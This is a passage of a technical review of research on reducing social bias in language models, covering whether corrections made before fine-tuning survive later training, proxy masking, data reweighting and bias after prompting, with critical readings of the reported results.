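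Adversarial debiasing doesn't need a word list, but it does need to know which group each training text is about or comes from. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to work out the group from the encoder's output, and training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary fail. With g for the encoder, h for the final layer, k for the adversary and a for the true group, the objective is

min over g and h, max over k: ℓ − ℓ_adv(k(g(x)), a)

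where ℓ_adv is the adversary's error. (The paper prints a plus sign, but a minus sign is needed to match its description.) If the adversary can't tell which tweets are in AAE, the final layer can't easily use dialect as a clue either.

The team used adversarial debiasing for dialect and gender, but not for identity terms, because there it produced useless classifiers. They used explanation regularisation for identity terms and dialect, since it was ineffective for gender.

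### Hate speech on Gab and Stormfront

The table shows each model's template gap and the share of harmless New York Times sentences it flagged. Lower numbers are better. The two middle rows describe models that the team first trained on the other hate speech dataset.

| Training | Gab, template gap | Gab, news FPR | Stormfront, template gap | Stormfront, news FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.01 | 27.9% | 11.51 | 26.9% |
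| Other dataset first, uncorrected | 14.00 | 33.3% | 8.26 | 23.0% |
| Other dataset first, corrected | 12.23 | 24.7% | 6.86 | 18.8% |
| Corrected directly | 4.20 | 18.8% | 3.80 | 16.3% |

Starting from a corrected model reduced the template gap by about 40% on both datasets compared with plain fine-tuning, and it kept the classifiers accurate. On Gab, the F1 score was 49.9, against 49.6 with plain fine-tuning. Direct correction reduced bias much more, but it lowered the F1 score to 43.4.

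Training on the other dataset without any correction (second row) produced at least 70% of the total improvement in each case. It reduced the template gap from 20.01 to 14.00 on Gab and from 11.51 to 8.26 on Stormfront. The correction reduced the gap by only a further 1.8 points on Gab and 1.4 on Stormfront, and the scores varied between training runs by about as much or more. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommends a similar control for debiased data, which is to fine-tune one model on the original dataset and another on the debiased version.

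The results were better on the news sentences, where the correction lowered the FPR by 8.6 points on Gab and 4.2 on Stormfront, compared with the same extra training without the correction. The Gab figure is uncertain because the uncorrected model's results varied a lot between runs. Together, the two tests suggest that some of the correction transferred, but they don't show precisely how much.

A much cruder method did nearly as well on the template test. Erasing RoBERTa's stored representations of the identity terms before plain fine-tuning gave gaps of 11.95 on Gab and 8.20 on Stormfront. But it also lowered F1 by about six points on Gab and four on Stormfront, so the corrected models' main advantage was that they remained accurate.

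The correction lasted much better when both rounds of training used the same dataset. In a separate experiment, the team split the Gab data into halves, corrected a model on one half and fine-tuned it on the other. The template gap was 10.02, compared with 17.67 for a model that went through both rounds without the correction. That margin of 7.7 points is over four times the margin when the correction came from Stormfront. Similarly, for models fine-tuned on Stormfront, the margin was 4.1 points when the correction came from the other half of Stormfront and 1.4 when it came from Gab. The experiments also used different amounts of data, but the comparison suggests that a new dataset can weaken a correction considerably even when the task is the same.

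### When transfer beat direct correction

Davidson's dataset is the only case where a correction from elsewhere worked better than correcting the model directly. The test was how many of the 20,000 AAE tweets each classifier flagged. The team treated all of these tweets as harmless, and in a sample checked by hand, 93% clearly were.

| Training on Davidson's tweets | AAE tweets flagged |
|---|---|
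| Plain fine-tuning | 21.2% |
| Direct explanation regularisation | 23.4% |
| Direct adversarial debiasing | 22.5% |
| Founta first, uncorrected | 21.0% |
| Founta first, explanation regularisation | 19.7% |
| Founta first, adversarial debiasing | 18.8% |

Both direct corrections made the bias slightly worse, probably because Davidson's dataset has very few harmless AAE tweets, since its builders searched for words associated with hate speech. A correction needs harmless AAE tweets to teach a model that AAE can be harmless, and Founta's dataset has more of them. This is a reason to start from a model corrected on other data when the local data are too skewed to correct.

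But the evidence for this approach is weaker than the table suggests. In another experiment, the team first trained a model on Stormfront and Founta's tweets together, without any correction, and then fine-tuned it on Davidson's. It flagged 18.9% of the AAE tweets, almost the same share as the best corrected model. More varied training data may help as much as the correction does.

The result is also odd because the corrections did not help when the team moved a model between two halves of Founta's own dataset. This should have been the easier test if corrections simply weaken as datasets become less similar. Models corrected on the first half and then fine-tuned on the second had FPRs of 28.9% and 30.7%, compared with 26.4% for plain fine-tuning on the second half.

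### From occupations to pronouns

The biggest change was from predicting occupations to resolving pronouns, and the debiased model ended up more biased than one that had skipped the first stage. A model fine-tuned only on OntoNotes had a gap of 8.04 points between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences on WinoBias. When the model was first trained to classify occupations, the gap rose to 10.54 points without debiasing and 9.27 points with it.

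Jin and colleagues point out that the correction still undid about half of the increase. That is a fair argument for transfer, although the difference of 1.3 points is within the variation between runs. But a developer would have no reason to use the corrected model, since fine-tuning RoBERTa directly would have been simpler and produced less bias. The extra training reduced bias on the hate speech templates but increased it here, so its effect is hard to predict without a test.

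### Correcting several biases at once

Anyone who releases a model for general use would want to correct more than one bias. The team tried this by training a single encoder on several datasets, each with its own final layer and correction. The results depended heavily on which datasets were combined.

Applying explanation regularisation to both upstream datasets, Gab and Founta's tweets, reduced bias after the model was fine-tuned on Stormfront. The template gap was 8.40, compared with 11.04 without corrections, and the false positive rate on news sentences fell from 22.9% to 16.3%.

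Replacing Gab with Stormfront in that pair lost most of the benefit. After fine-tuning on Gab, the template gap was 12.29 with explanation regularisation on both upstream datasets, almost the same as the 12.43 without corrections. With adversarial debiasing for dialect instead, the gap was 21.25, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The two versions flagged 31.6% and 34.2% of the news sentences, compared with 27.9% after plain fine-tuning and 24.7% when the correction came from Stormfront alone. The larger dataset may have dominated the encoder, since Founta's training set has about 41,000 examples and Stormfront's about 8,000, but nobody tested this.

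A model corrected for all three biases produced the best pronoun result in the paper, a gap of 4.93 points, but in only one run out of six. The other five runs produced classifiers that could barely do the task. A more stable version had a gap of 8.67 points, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Adding another corrected dataset therefore doesn't reliably add another lasting correction, and it can damage an earlier one.

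### Why a correction might survive

Jin and colleagues looked for an explanation in the gradient of word importance, which describes how sensitive a word's importance is to small changes in the model's weights. A simple approximation shows why this matters. Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights θ in the direction that reduces the new task's error ℓ. With a step size of η, the importance of a word changes by roughly

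Δφ ≈ −η (∇φ · ∇ℓ)

where ∇φ and ∇ℓ are the gradients of the word's importance and of the error. If ∇φ is close to zero, a step of fine-tuning will hardly change how much the classifier relies on the word, even if the new data reward it for doing so.

In the models corrected with explanation regularisation, identity terms had low importance and a small gradient throughout fine-tuning. The first stage can end with a model that classifies well without the identity terms, in which case the gradients from the task and the penalty are both small. It can also end with the task still pushing the model towards those terms while the penalty counteracts it. Removing the penalty in the second stage would then let the old association return. The team suggest that a correction is more likely to last in the first case.

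This account is plausible, but the team measured the gradient without changing it independently, so they did not show that the gradient causes the correction to last. The account also covers only words on the list, so a model could keep ignoring "Muslim" and still learn to react to "mosque".

Because fine-tuning can undo a correction, the team tried freezing the encoder and training only the new final layer. When they moved a model from Stormfront to Gab, this cut the template gap from 12.23 to 7.82. In the other direction, the gap rose from 6.86 to 8.24, and the FPR on news sentences rose from 18.8% to 35.4%. From Founta's tweets to Davidson's, freezing raised the share of AAE tweets flagged from 18.8% to 35.2% and lowered general accuracy from 91.2% to 83.3%. Letting the encoder change but penalising large changes did not help overall.

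They attribute this to the frozen encoder, which can't adapt to the new task, so the final layer relies on simple clues that happen to predict the label. The old encoder may not represent subtler differences, such as the one between an insult and a joke on the new site. The debiasing therefore carries over only if the model can adapt enough to learn the new task properly.

The paper cautions that correcting a model upstream does not work as well as correcting it on the downstream task, and that downstream users may still need to evaluate bias. In 2022, Steed and colleagues likewise found that reducing bias in a pretrained model did little to reduce it after fine-tuning. Correcting at both stages was not consistently better than correcting only on the downstream task. The template gap on Gab was 3.36 with both corrections and 4.20 with only the downstream one, but on Stormfront it was 4.53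 with both and 3.80 with only the downstream one.

### Storing the correction in a small module

Later researchers tried to protect the correction by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged and training a small number of separate weights to hold it. Some used adapters, which are small networks inserted into each layer. Others used prefix tuning or prompt tuning, which add learned vectors in front of the text or its internal representation, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small matrices to the existing weights. Many of these modules are trained on gender-swapped text, so experiments with them come closer than the 2020 experiments to testing whether a data-level correction can transfer.

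Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, trained an adapter for BERT on gender-swapped text from Wikipedia and books. The adapter added about 885,000 weights to BERT's 110 million. They then fine-tuned the model on MNLI, the textual inference dataset, and tested it on 1.9 million artificial sentence pairs such as "The woman bought a car" and "The physician bought a car". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is always "neutral". A model that gives another answer is probably using a gender stereotype.

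When Lauscher and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, including the adapter's, most of the correction disappeared, which they called "fairness forgetting". After 10,000 training examples the model was still much less biased than ordinary BERT, but after 25,000 of MNLI's almost 393,000 examples, much of that advantage had gone. The bias score varied widely between runs, so the exact point at which the effect fades is uncertain.

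To solve this, they froze both BERT and the debiasing adapter and trained a second adapter for the new task. This differs from freezing the encoder in the 2020 experiments because the new adapter can change how every layer processes the text.

Two years later, Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023), in *PEFTDebias*, tried a different setup on the same task, with the same kind of test. They trained modules on gender-swapped biographies and froze them, but let fine-tuning change BERT itself. The table compares the two studies, and higher is better in both columns.

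| Study and method | "Neutral" answers | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lauscher, ordinary BERT | 1.0% | 84.8% |
| Lauscher, everything trainable | 12.7% | 84.1% |
| Lauscher, BERT and debiasing adapter frozen | 55.7% | 81.3% |
| Agarwal, ordinary BERT | 2% | 80.5% |
| Agarwal, only the adapter frozen | 2% | 80.1% |
| Agarwal, only the prompt vectors frozen | 21% | 80.0% |

In the second study, freezing only the adapter had no effect, presumably because the rest of BERT could still learn the stereotype. LoRA and a method that changes only selected weights also failed. Only prompt tuning kept a noticeable part of the correction. The two studies used different swapped text, but their results suggest that freezing the adapter isn't enough if training can still change the rest of the model.

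The 55.7% also needs some caution because Lauscher and colleagues do not report a model with BERT frozen, a task adapter and no debiasing adapter. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the gender-swapped text and how much from changing fewer weights during fine-tuning. Even at its best, the model answered 44% of the pairs incorrectly.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained modules on Gab data with identity terms swapped, then transferred them to another large hate speech dataset. The FPR gap in the new data was 0.31 to 0.34 with the modules and 0.34 with plain fine-tuning. On template sentences, it was 0.00 to 0.01 with the modules and 0.03 without them. Agarwal and colleagues describe the transfer as effective, but the gap in the new data shrank by at most 0.03, and plain fine-tuning had left little bias on the templates to correct.

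Debiasing can also carry over but make the model worse at the new task. In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) trained separate adapters for gender, race, religion and profession, using longer lists of swaps than earlier work. They froze BERT and one debiasing adapter at a time, then trained a task adapter to rate how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.78 without debiasing to 0.66 with the gender adapter and about 0.45 with the others, because the models had started giving similar scores to almost everything. For example, BERT gave 1.25 out of 5 to a sentence about a man flying a plane and one about a train crash, while the model with the gender adapter gave them 3.16. Judged by the bias measure alone, these models would look successful, as would a toxicity classifier that never flags anything.

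Combining the four adapters through an extra layer trained on the new task solved this problem. The correlation rose to 0.84, and the average difference between groups fell from 0.11 to 0.07. On Jigsaw's toxicity data, the combined model scored 0.89 on a measure that combines accuracy and bias, compared with 0.88 for BERT and 0.86 or 0.87 for single adapters. It also did slightly better on comments that mention mental illness, which none of the adapters had covered. These gains are small, and the extra layer must be retrained for each task.

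Other work on modules provides less evidence about transfer to new datasets. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (Kumar, Lesota and colleagues, 2023) used adversarial debiasing to build adapters that a developer can switch on and off. On Founta's tweets, a separate classifier's success at recovering the dialect fell from 96% to 74%, where 50% is chance, with almost no loss of accuracy on the task. But the researchers trained and tested each adapter on the same dataset, and they warn that the debiasing may not generalise to other domains.

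*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) found that adapters trained on Wikipedia text with gendered words swapped reduced BERT's gender score on CrowS-Pairs from 57.3% to 51.7%, where 50% is ideal. The same approach was weaker for race and religion, and prompt tuning raised BERT's religion score from 62.9% to 83.1%. The paper's only test after fine-tuning both trained and tested the model on WinoBias, which balances stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, so it can't show whether a correction would survive training on biased data.

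### Adding the correction after fine-tuning

A separate debiasing module can also be added after fine-tuning instead of before it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, trained LoRA modules for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which are much larger than BERT. Training made stereotyped sentences from StereoSet less likely and anti-stereotyped versions more likely, while a penalty limited changes to the model's behaviour on unrelated text. The correction carried over to CrowS-Pairs, where Llama's scores fell from 60.3% to 49.6% for gender and from 74.3% to 52.4% for religion.

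A simpler method in the same study, which only trained the models on the anti-stereotyped sentences, transferred much less evenly. For gender, it lowered Mistral's StereoSet score from 69.8% to 52.0%, close to ideal, but its CrowS-Pairs score only from 63.0% to 58.8%. In Llama, it lowered the StereoSet score modestly, from 75.3% to 69.1%, but overshot on CrowS-Pairs, from 60.3% to 40.1%. Developers who checked only StereoSet would have overestimated the debiasing in Mistral and missed the reversed bias in Llama.

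Liu and colleagues then added modules trained on the base models to versions of those models that had been further trained to follow instructions, and the corrections still worked. They conclude that the biases form during pretraining and persist through later training.

The order seems to matter in smaller models too. *GRADIEND* (2025) tested a method that edits a model's weights directly, either before or after fine-tuning on a pronoun task. GPT-2 lost the correction when it was fine-tuned afterwards. Applying the correction after fine-tuning prevented this, sometimes with a slight loss of accuracy. Correcting first lets many people reuse the same model, whereas correcting last means repeating the step for every fine-tuned version. A ready-made correction of this kind targets biases in the model it was trained on, so it may miss new biases from the downstream data.

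## Whether bias comes from pretraining or from the new task's data

Jin and colleagues showed that a correction can partly survive later fine-tuning, but not how much the pretrained model's bias affects the finished classifier. If most of the classifier's bias comes from pretraining, the model's maker could correct it once for everybody, but if most of it comes from the new task's data, each user has to correct their own data.

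In 2022, Steed and colleagues gave the name "bias transfer hypothesis" to the idea that a pretrained model's stereotypes carry over into the tasks people fine-tune it for and cause harm there. Their experiments mostly went against it, because bias in two fine-tuned classifiers was much more closely related to the task data than to the pretrained model. But simple corrections to the task data didn't work. When people adapt a model by prompting, with no task data, the pretrained model's stereotypes do seem to carry over.

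### Two tasks, each with two measures of bias

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. In the first, the model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had, using more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. In the second, it detected toxicity in the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used, with a focus on 50 identity terms.

For occupations, the upstream measure was the template test with sentences like "she is a surgeon". The downstream measure was the true positive rate (TPR) for "she" divided by the TPR for "he".

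For toxicity, they had RoBERTa fill the blank in sentences such as "gay people are ___" and used a second model to rate how negative the 20 likeliest words were. The downstream measure was the false positive rate (FPR) on harmless comments that mention a term, divided by the FPR on all harmless comments. (The printed equation conditions on toxic comments, but the text of the paper describes harmless ones, as a false positive rate requires.)

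### Changing the pretrained model

The team altered RoBERTa in three ways before fine-tuning it. They replaced all its weights with random ones, which is the same as skipping pretraining. They added random noise to the vectors that represent words. And they applied SentDebias, a method that compares sentences differing only in their gendered words, finds the directions v in which the resulting vectors differ, and subtracts them from each vector h:

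ĥ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

The standard strength γ is 1, but the experiments used values up to 50. All three methods change the model rather than its training text, so they test whether upstream bias matters, not whether the effect of correcting the data lasts.

The table shows how closely the pattern of bias after each change matched the original pattern. A correlation of 1 means that the occupations or identity terms that scored relatively high or low before the change still did afterwards, and 0 means that the original pattern was gone.

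| Change before fine-tuning | Occupations, upstream | Occupations, downstream | Toxicity, upstream | Toxicity, downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the most informative because that model had no pretraining. After fine-tuning on the biographies, it had almost the same pattern of bias as ordinary RoBERTa, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the bias. It was a somewhat worse classifier, with 80.4% accuracy against RoBERTa's 86.3%.

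These correlations don't measure the size of the bias, because the correlation would still be 1 if every occupation's gap halved. But for occupations, the size hardly changed either. At every strength of SentDebias, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the biography used "he" as when it used "she".

The results for toxicity were less clear. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, so pretraining contributed to it. But the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and may have grown.

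### Swapping the pretraining text or the task data

One objection to the SentDebias result is that the method may hide bias without removing it. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, trained a simple classifier to guess the stereotyped gender of words like "nurse" and "mechanic" from a model's vectors. It was right 78% of the time with ordinary BERT-large and 76% after SentDebias, though its average confidence fell from 0.20 to 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is certainty. The vectors still contained gender information that a classifier could learn to use during fine-tuning.

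They also argue that Steed and colleagues' template test is a poor test of SentDebias, which mostly changes the vectors of the gendered words themselves and so gets a good score almost automatically. This objection weakens the SentDebias result but doesn't affect the result for the model without pretraining.

Tokpo and colleagues then tested data-level debiasing directly. They took versions of BERT and ALBERT that Webster and colleagues had pretrained on gender-swapped text and fine-tuned them on either ordinary or gender-swapped task data. One task was predicting 14 occupations with very unequal numbers of men and women, and the other was detecting toxic comments about men and women. The table gives the gaps between the genders in percentage points.

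| Where they swapped gender | Occupations, BERT (TPR gap) | Occupations, ALBERT (TPR gap) | Toxicity, BERT (FPR gap) | Toxicity, ALBERT (FPR gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.5 | 13.8 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| Pretraining text only | 13.2 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Task data only | 12.2 | 12.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| Both | 11.6 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Swapping only the pretraining text made almost no difference to either model on either task. Swapping the task data cut the gap in toxicity detection by about half for BERT and three-quarters for ALBERT. The paper recommends doing both, but the evidence that this works better than swapping the task data alone is weak. The occupation gaps varied by about two points between runs, which is as large as the differences between methods, and doing both left ALBERT with a slightly larger toxicity gap than swapping the task data alone.

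In the occupation task, BERT nearly stopped using the listed gendered words after training on swapped task data, but 90% of the TPR gap remained. Exchanging those words in a biography changed BERT's predicted probability by 5.1 percentage points on average after training on ordinary task data, and by only 0.8 points after training on swapped data. Most of the gap must therefore have come from something else in the biographies.

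### What predicts the bias

Steed and colleagues used a regression to compare the influence of pretraining with that of the task data. For a version m of the model, an occupation y and a template sentence s, they estimated

log TPB(m, y) = β₀ + β₁ PRB(m, y, s) + β₂ π(y) + f(s) + c(m)

TPB is the ratio of the TPR for "she" to the TPR for "he". PRB, the pronoun ranking bias, is how much more strongly the model links the occupation with "she" than with "he" before fine-tuning. π is the share of the occupation's biographies that use "she". f and c absorb general differences between templates and between versions of the model. If the bias transfer hypothesis is right, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂.

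Across the pretrained versions, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of "she" biographies therefore went with a TPR ratio about 6.5% higher, since e^0.0633 is about 1.065. A drop of 0.3 in upstream bias, which SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a ratio only 0.5% higher, whereas the hypothesis predicts a lower ratio.

For unmodified RoBERTa, the template test alone explained 3% of the variation in the TPR ratio. Adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%. The 140 data points behind these figures cover 28 occupations with five templates each, so there are only 28 separate outcomes to explain.

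In the same analysis, pretraining played a larger role in toxicity. The false positive measure was 3.7% higher when RoBERTa's completions of sentences about a group were more negative by 0.1, or one standard deviation. A rise of ten percentage points in the toxic share of comments mentioning the group was associated with a 6.3% increase in the measure.

The paper concludes that bias in the task data explains most of the link between upstream and downstream bias. That holds for occupations but is doubtful for toxicity. In unmodified RoBERTa, the coefficient for upstream bias in toxicity was 0.569 without the toxic share in the regression and 0.568 with it. If the task data explained the link, including the toxic share should have shrunk the coefficient. Pretraining and the task data seem to have contributed separately.

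### Equal numbers of pronouns, the same bias

Although the share of women in an occupation predicts the bias well, Steed and colleagues found that evening out that share hardly changed the pattern of bias. They removed biographies with the more common pronoun until the two pronouns were equally common in every occupation. The resulting pattern of bias had a correlation of 0.94 with the original.

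The two results are compatible because the share of women is a sign of other differences between the biographies. Suppose, for example, that the word "care" appears in 80% of nurses' biographies, 60% of female surgeons' and 20% of male surgeons'. Even without being given any pronouns, the classifier learns to call somebody a nurse if the biography contains "care" and a surgeon if it doesn't.

| | Original data | Equal pronouns |
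|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, "he" and "she" | 900 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Nurses, "he" and "she" | 100 and 900 | 100 and 100 |
| Nurses among biographies with "care" | 77% | 67% |
| "He" surgeons recognised | 80% | 80% |
| "She" surgeons recognised | 40% | 40% |

The word "care" indicates a nurse in both datasets, so the classifier learns the same rule and makes the same errors. Deleting 800 male surgeons changes the counts but not the female surgeons' biographies. The counts still predict bias across occupations, because in a job with few women, the typical biography is a man's and women's biographies tend to resemble it less.

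Pretraining adds to the problem because RoBERTa learns from general text which words tend to occur together. It can then connect "mother" or "yoga" with women, and women with certain jobs, even if the task data contain few examples of these associations.

The toxicity experiments isolate the effect of pretraining better. When the team removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias in pretrained RoBERTa still correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern. The model labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic. Since that word was no longer in the task data, the association must have depended on pretraining. In a model without pretraining, the same deletion eliminated the original pattern (a correlation of 0.09), although that model was a far worse toxicity classifier even before the deletion.

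For toxicity, neither pretraining nor the task data was enough to explain the results alone. A developer who cleans only the pretrained model or only the task data may still get bias from the other.

### Masking the proxies as well

Several members of the same team looked for a better way to clean the task data in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022). They suggest that deleting words like "she" fails because of how models like BERT learn. In pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses hidden words from the words around them, so it learns to infer "she" from a nearby "husband". After a developer deletes "she" from the task data, the model can still infer it from "husband".

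Their remedy is to mask the proxies too. To find them, they measured how much more often a word x appears with an identity word a than chance would predict:

nPMI(x, a) = log [ p(x, a) / (p(x) p(a)) ] / −log p(x, a)

The score is 0 if the two words are independent and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose "husband" appears in 2% of biographies, "she" in 50%, and both in 1.6%. If the words were independent, they would appear together in only 1%, so the score is log 1.6 divided by −log 0.016, or about 0.11. The developer masks every word that scores above a threshold, which the team chose for accuracy on a separate part of the data.

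They compared this with masking only the identity words and masking 30% of all words at random. The TPR gap in the table is the root mean square of the gaps across the 28 occupations, and the FPR is an average over identity terms in artificial template sentences.

| What they masked in the task data | Occupations, TPR gap (points) | Occupations, accuracy | Toxicity, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.5 | 86.0% | 7.3% |
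| Identity words | 10.3 | 85.9% | 7.7% |
| Random words | 11.0 | 85.4% | 7.7% |
| Identity words and proxies | 8.8 | 84.4% | 1.8% |

For toxicity, masking only the identity words had no effect, as in the earlier experiments, but masking the proxies as well cut the false positive rate by three-quarters. Ordinary BERT had flagged every harmless template sentence containing "gay" as toxic. Masking the proxies lowered that rate to 38% according to the paper's text, or about 18% according to one of its captions.

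The method also helped on real comments, where the average FPR fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. But accuracy on comments that mention identity terms dropped from 90.7% to 89.8%. This may be because the proxies for "gay" included slurs and words like "die", which are often good evidence of abuse.

In the occupation results, masking the proxies gave the smallest gap, and for models (people who pose for photographs) the gap fell from about 36 points to 12. These results are harder to interpret because masking random words did nearly as well as masking pronouns. Part of the improvement may come from making the classifier depend less on any single word.

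Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), working at the bank Wells Fargo, reached a similar result in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They repeated much of the 2022 study with BERT and again found that balancing the pronouns made no difference to bias. They then deleted likely proxies for gender from the biographies, choosing the top 75 common words whose vectors lay close to those of "he" and "she". Bias fell for every occupation. The abstract credits "slight changes to co-occurrence rates" in the task data, but bias fell only when they deleted the proxies, not when they changed the rates of pronouns.

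Both teams drew their proxies from the dataset they then tested on. A list of proxies, like a list of identity terms, may not suit other text, so a developer who moves to a new dataset would have to search for proxies again.

### Balancing thousands of words at once

A more ambitious approach is to balance all words across the labels at once, so that the model has no proxy left to use. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this on tasks unrelated to social groups, such as textual inference and spotting duplicate questions. They chose these tasks because no single word should determine the answer, though in practice some words nearly do. In SNLI, an inference dataset, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" had the label "contradiction" and only 13 had another label.

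They gave each training example i a weight qᵢ, chosen so that for every word j and every label y, as nearly as possible,

Σ qᵢ [j in i, and i has label y] / Σ qᵢ [j in i] = 1 / (number of labels)

The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. For SNLI, this meant balancing 3,866 words together, and the average imbalance fell from 0.057 to 0.040. It fell by about 70% in each of two other datasets but rose in a fourth, so the researchers dropped that one.

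To test the trained models, Serrano and colleagues checked whether they did better on examples where a word had its usual label than on those where it had an unusual one. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted data still did so on SNLI and on the duplicate questions. The evidence of bias was weaker than before but still overwhelming, with p-values of at most 0.000012. (A p-value measures how strong the evidence is and not how large the bias is.)

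One reason is that balancing single words can unbalance combinations of them. In a sample of 200 word pairs from SNLI, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122, and it also rose in the other two datasets. A model can then learn to predict the label from word pairs instead of single words. Reweighting also can't add new examples, so the model still trains on only 13 examples of "nobody" that aren't labeled as contradictions, however heavily each one is weighted.

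Networks trained from scratch were biased too, so this kind of correction can fail even without pretraining. In the third dataset, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, the networks trained from scratch showed strong bias, while the pretrained models showed little before reweighting and no clear bias afterwards. Pretraining may have helped here, perhaps by giving the model a better way to do the task than counting words.

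Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the training data may not be enough to reduce bias. This is stronger than their experiments support, since they tested only reweighting, and masking proxies reduced social bias in Panda and colleagues' experiments. But Serrano and colleagues' results do support what Zhou and colleagues found with filtered tweets, that counting words in the data is a poor way to check whether a correction has worked.

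### When there is no task data

All of these experiments used fine-tuning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) warn that people could conclude from these experiments that bias in a pretrained model doesn't matter. They tested four models that users normally adapt by prompting: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The smallest has about 7 billion weights, compared with 125 million for the RoBERTa model in the 2022 study.

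They used the WinoBias sentences about people's jobs. Their measure, selection bias, is the difference between how often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is "he" and when it is "she". If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 50% of those with "she", the score for carpenters is 30 points. The overall score is the average absolute difference across 40 occupations.

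Sivakumar and colleagues applied the same bias measure first to the probabilities the model gave each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then to its answers to a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94 in every model. For every occupation, Llama 3 8B was biased in the same direction under both methods, and that direction matched the stereotypes in US labour statistics.

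They also found correlations for other groups, using questions from the BBQ-lite benchmark, ranging from at least 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation to 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socio-economic status. The figure for age is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from just two classes, old and not old, over five runs. A correlation between two tight clusters of points will be close to 1 or −1 almost regardless of how large the bias is.

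Prompting can also change the amount of bias even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, selection bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the model answered multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 27.7% to 7.3% on sentences where grammar determines the answer, but rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%, on ambiguous ones. The stereotypes kept their direction, but in some conditions they influenced the answers much less.

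### Prompts that try to remove the bias

Many users can change only the prompt, so the team tested several ways to write fairer prompts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The last column is the correlation with the model's bias before prompting, and a negative value means that the stereotypes tended to reverse.

| Prompt | Selection bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8% | 0.98 |
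| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Explanation of stereotypes before the answer | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that all members of a job are of the unexpected gender | 18.1% | −0.62 |
| Statement that most are | 9.3% | −0.47 |

Telling the model to be fair hardly helped, and asking it to reflect on stereotypes made the bias slightly worse. The placeholder method worked far better. It makes the model answer first with neutral terms in place of the original ones, so it has to rely on the facts in the sentence. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.3%.

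Stating the opposite stereotype, for example that all flutists are men, replaced one bias with another. When the statement said "all", Llama was right 95% of the time if the answer went against the usual stereotype and only 80% of the time if the answer matched it.

No remedy reliably broke the correlation in all four models. With placeholders, it was still 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. But placeholders substantially reduced the amount of bias in these models too, so the finding that no remedy works consistently depends partly on using the correlation as the test. Users would probably care more about how often a model gives a biased answer than whether the remaining bias follows the old pattern. On BBQ-lite, though, the remedies' effects on the correlation also varied from group to group.

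Worked examples gave a similar result. A hundred examples that contradicted stereotypes, with more for the occupations where Llama 3 8B was most biased, cut selection bias to 15.1%, but the correlation was still 0.91. Choosing examples is the closest thing in prompting to correcting the task data, and it weakened the model's original biases without removing them.

### Why the two sets of results differ

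The adaptation method is probably the most important difference. Fine-tuning on biographies gives RoBERTa hundreds of thousands of new examples of who does which job. A prompt adds anywhere from a few sentences to a hundred examples, so there is little new data to counteract the stereotypes the model already had.

The studies also differ in their measures. Steed and colleagues compared a test of pronouns in templates with errors on real biographies, so a weak relationship might partly reflect a mismatch between the two measures. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided this by using one measure for both sides of their comparison, but they also used the same sentences and the same weights, and changed only how they asked the question. A high correlation is therefore close to what anyone would expect, and is weak evidence about whether a stereotype found in one test will show up in a quite different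 task.

The models also differ in size and in how they learn. RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas Llama and the others learn to predict the next word from the text before it. None of these studies varied the type of model while keeping the adaptation and the measure the same, so we can't tell how much these differences matter.

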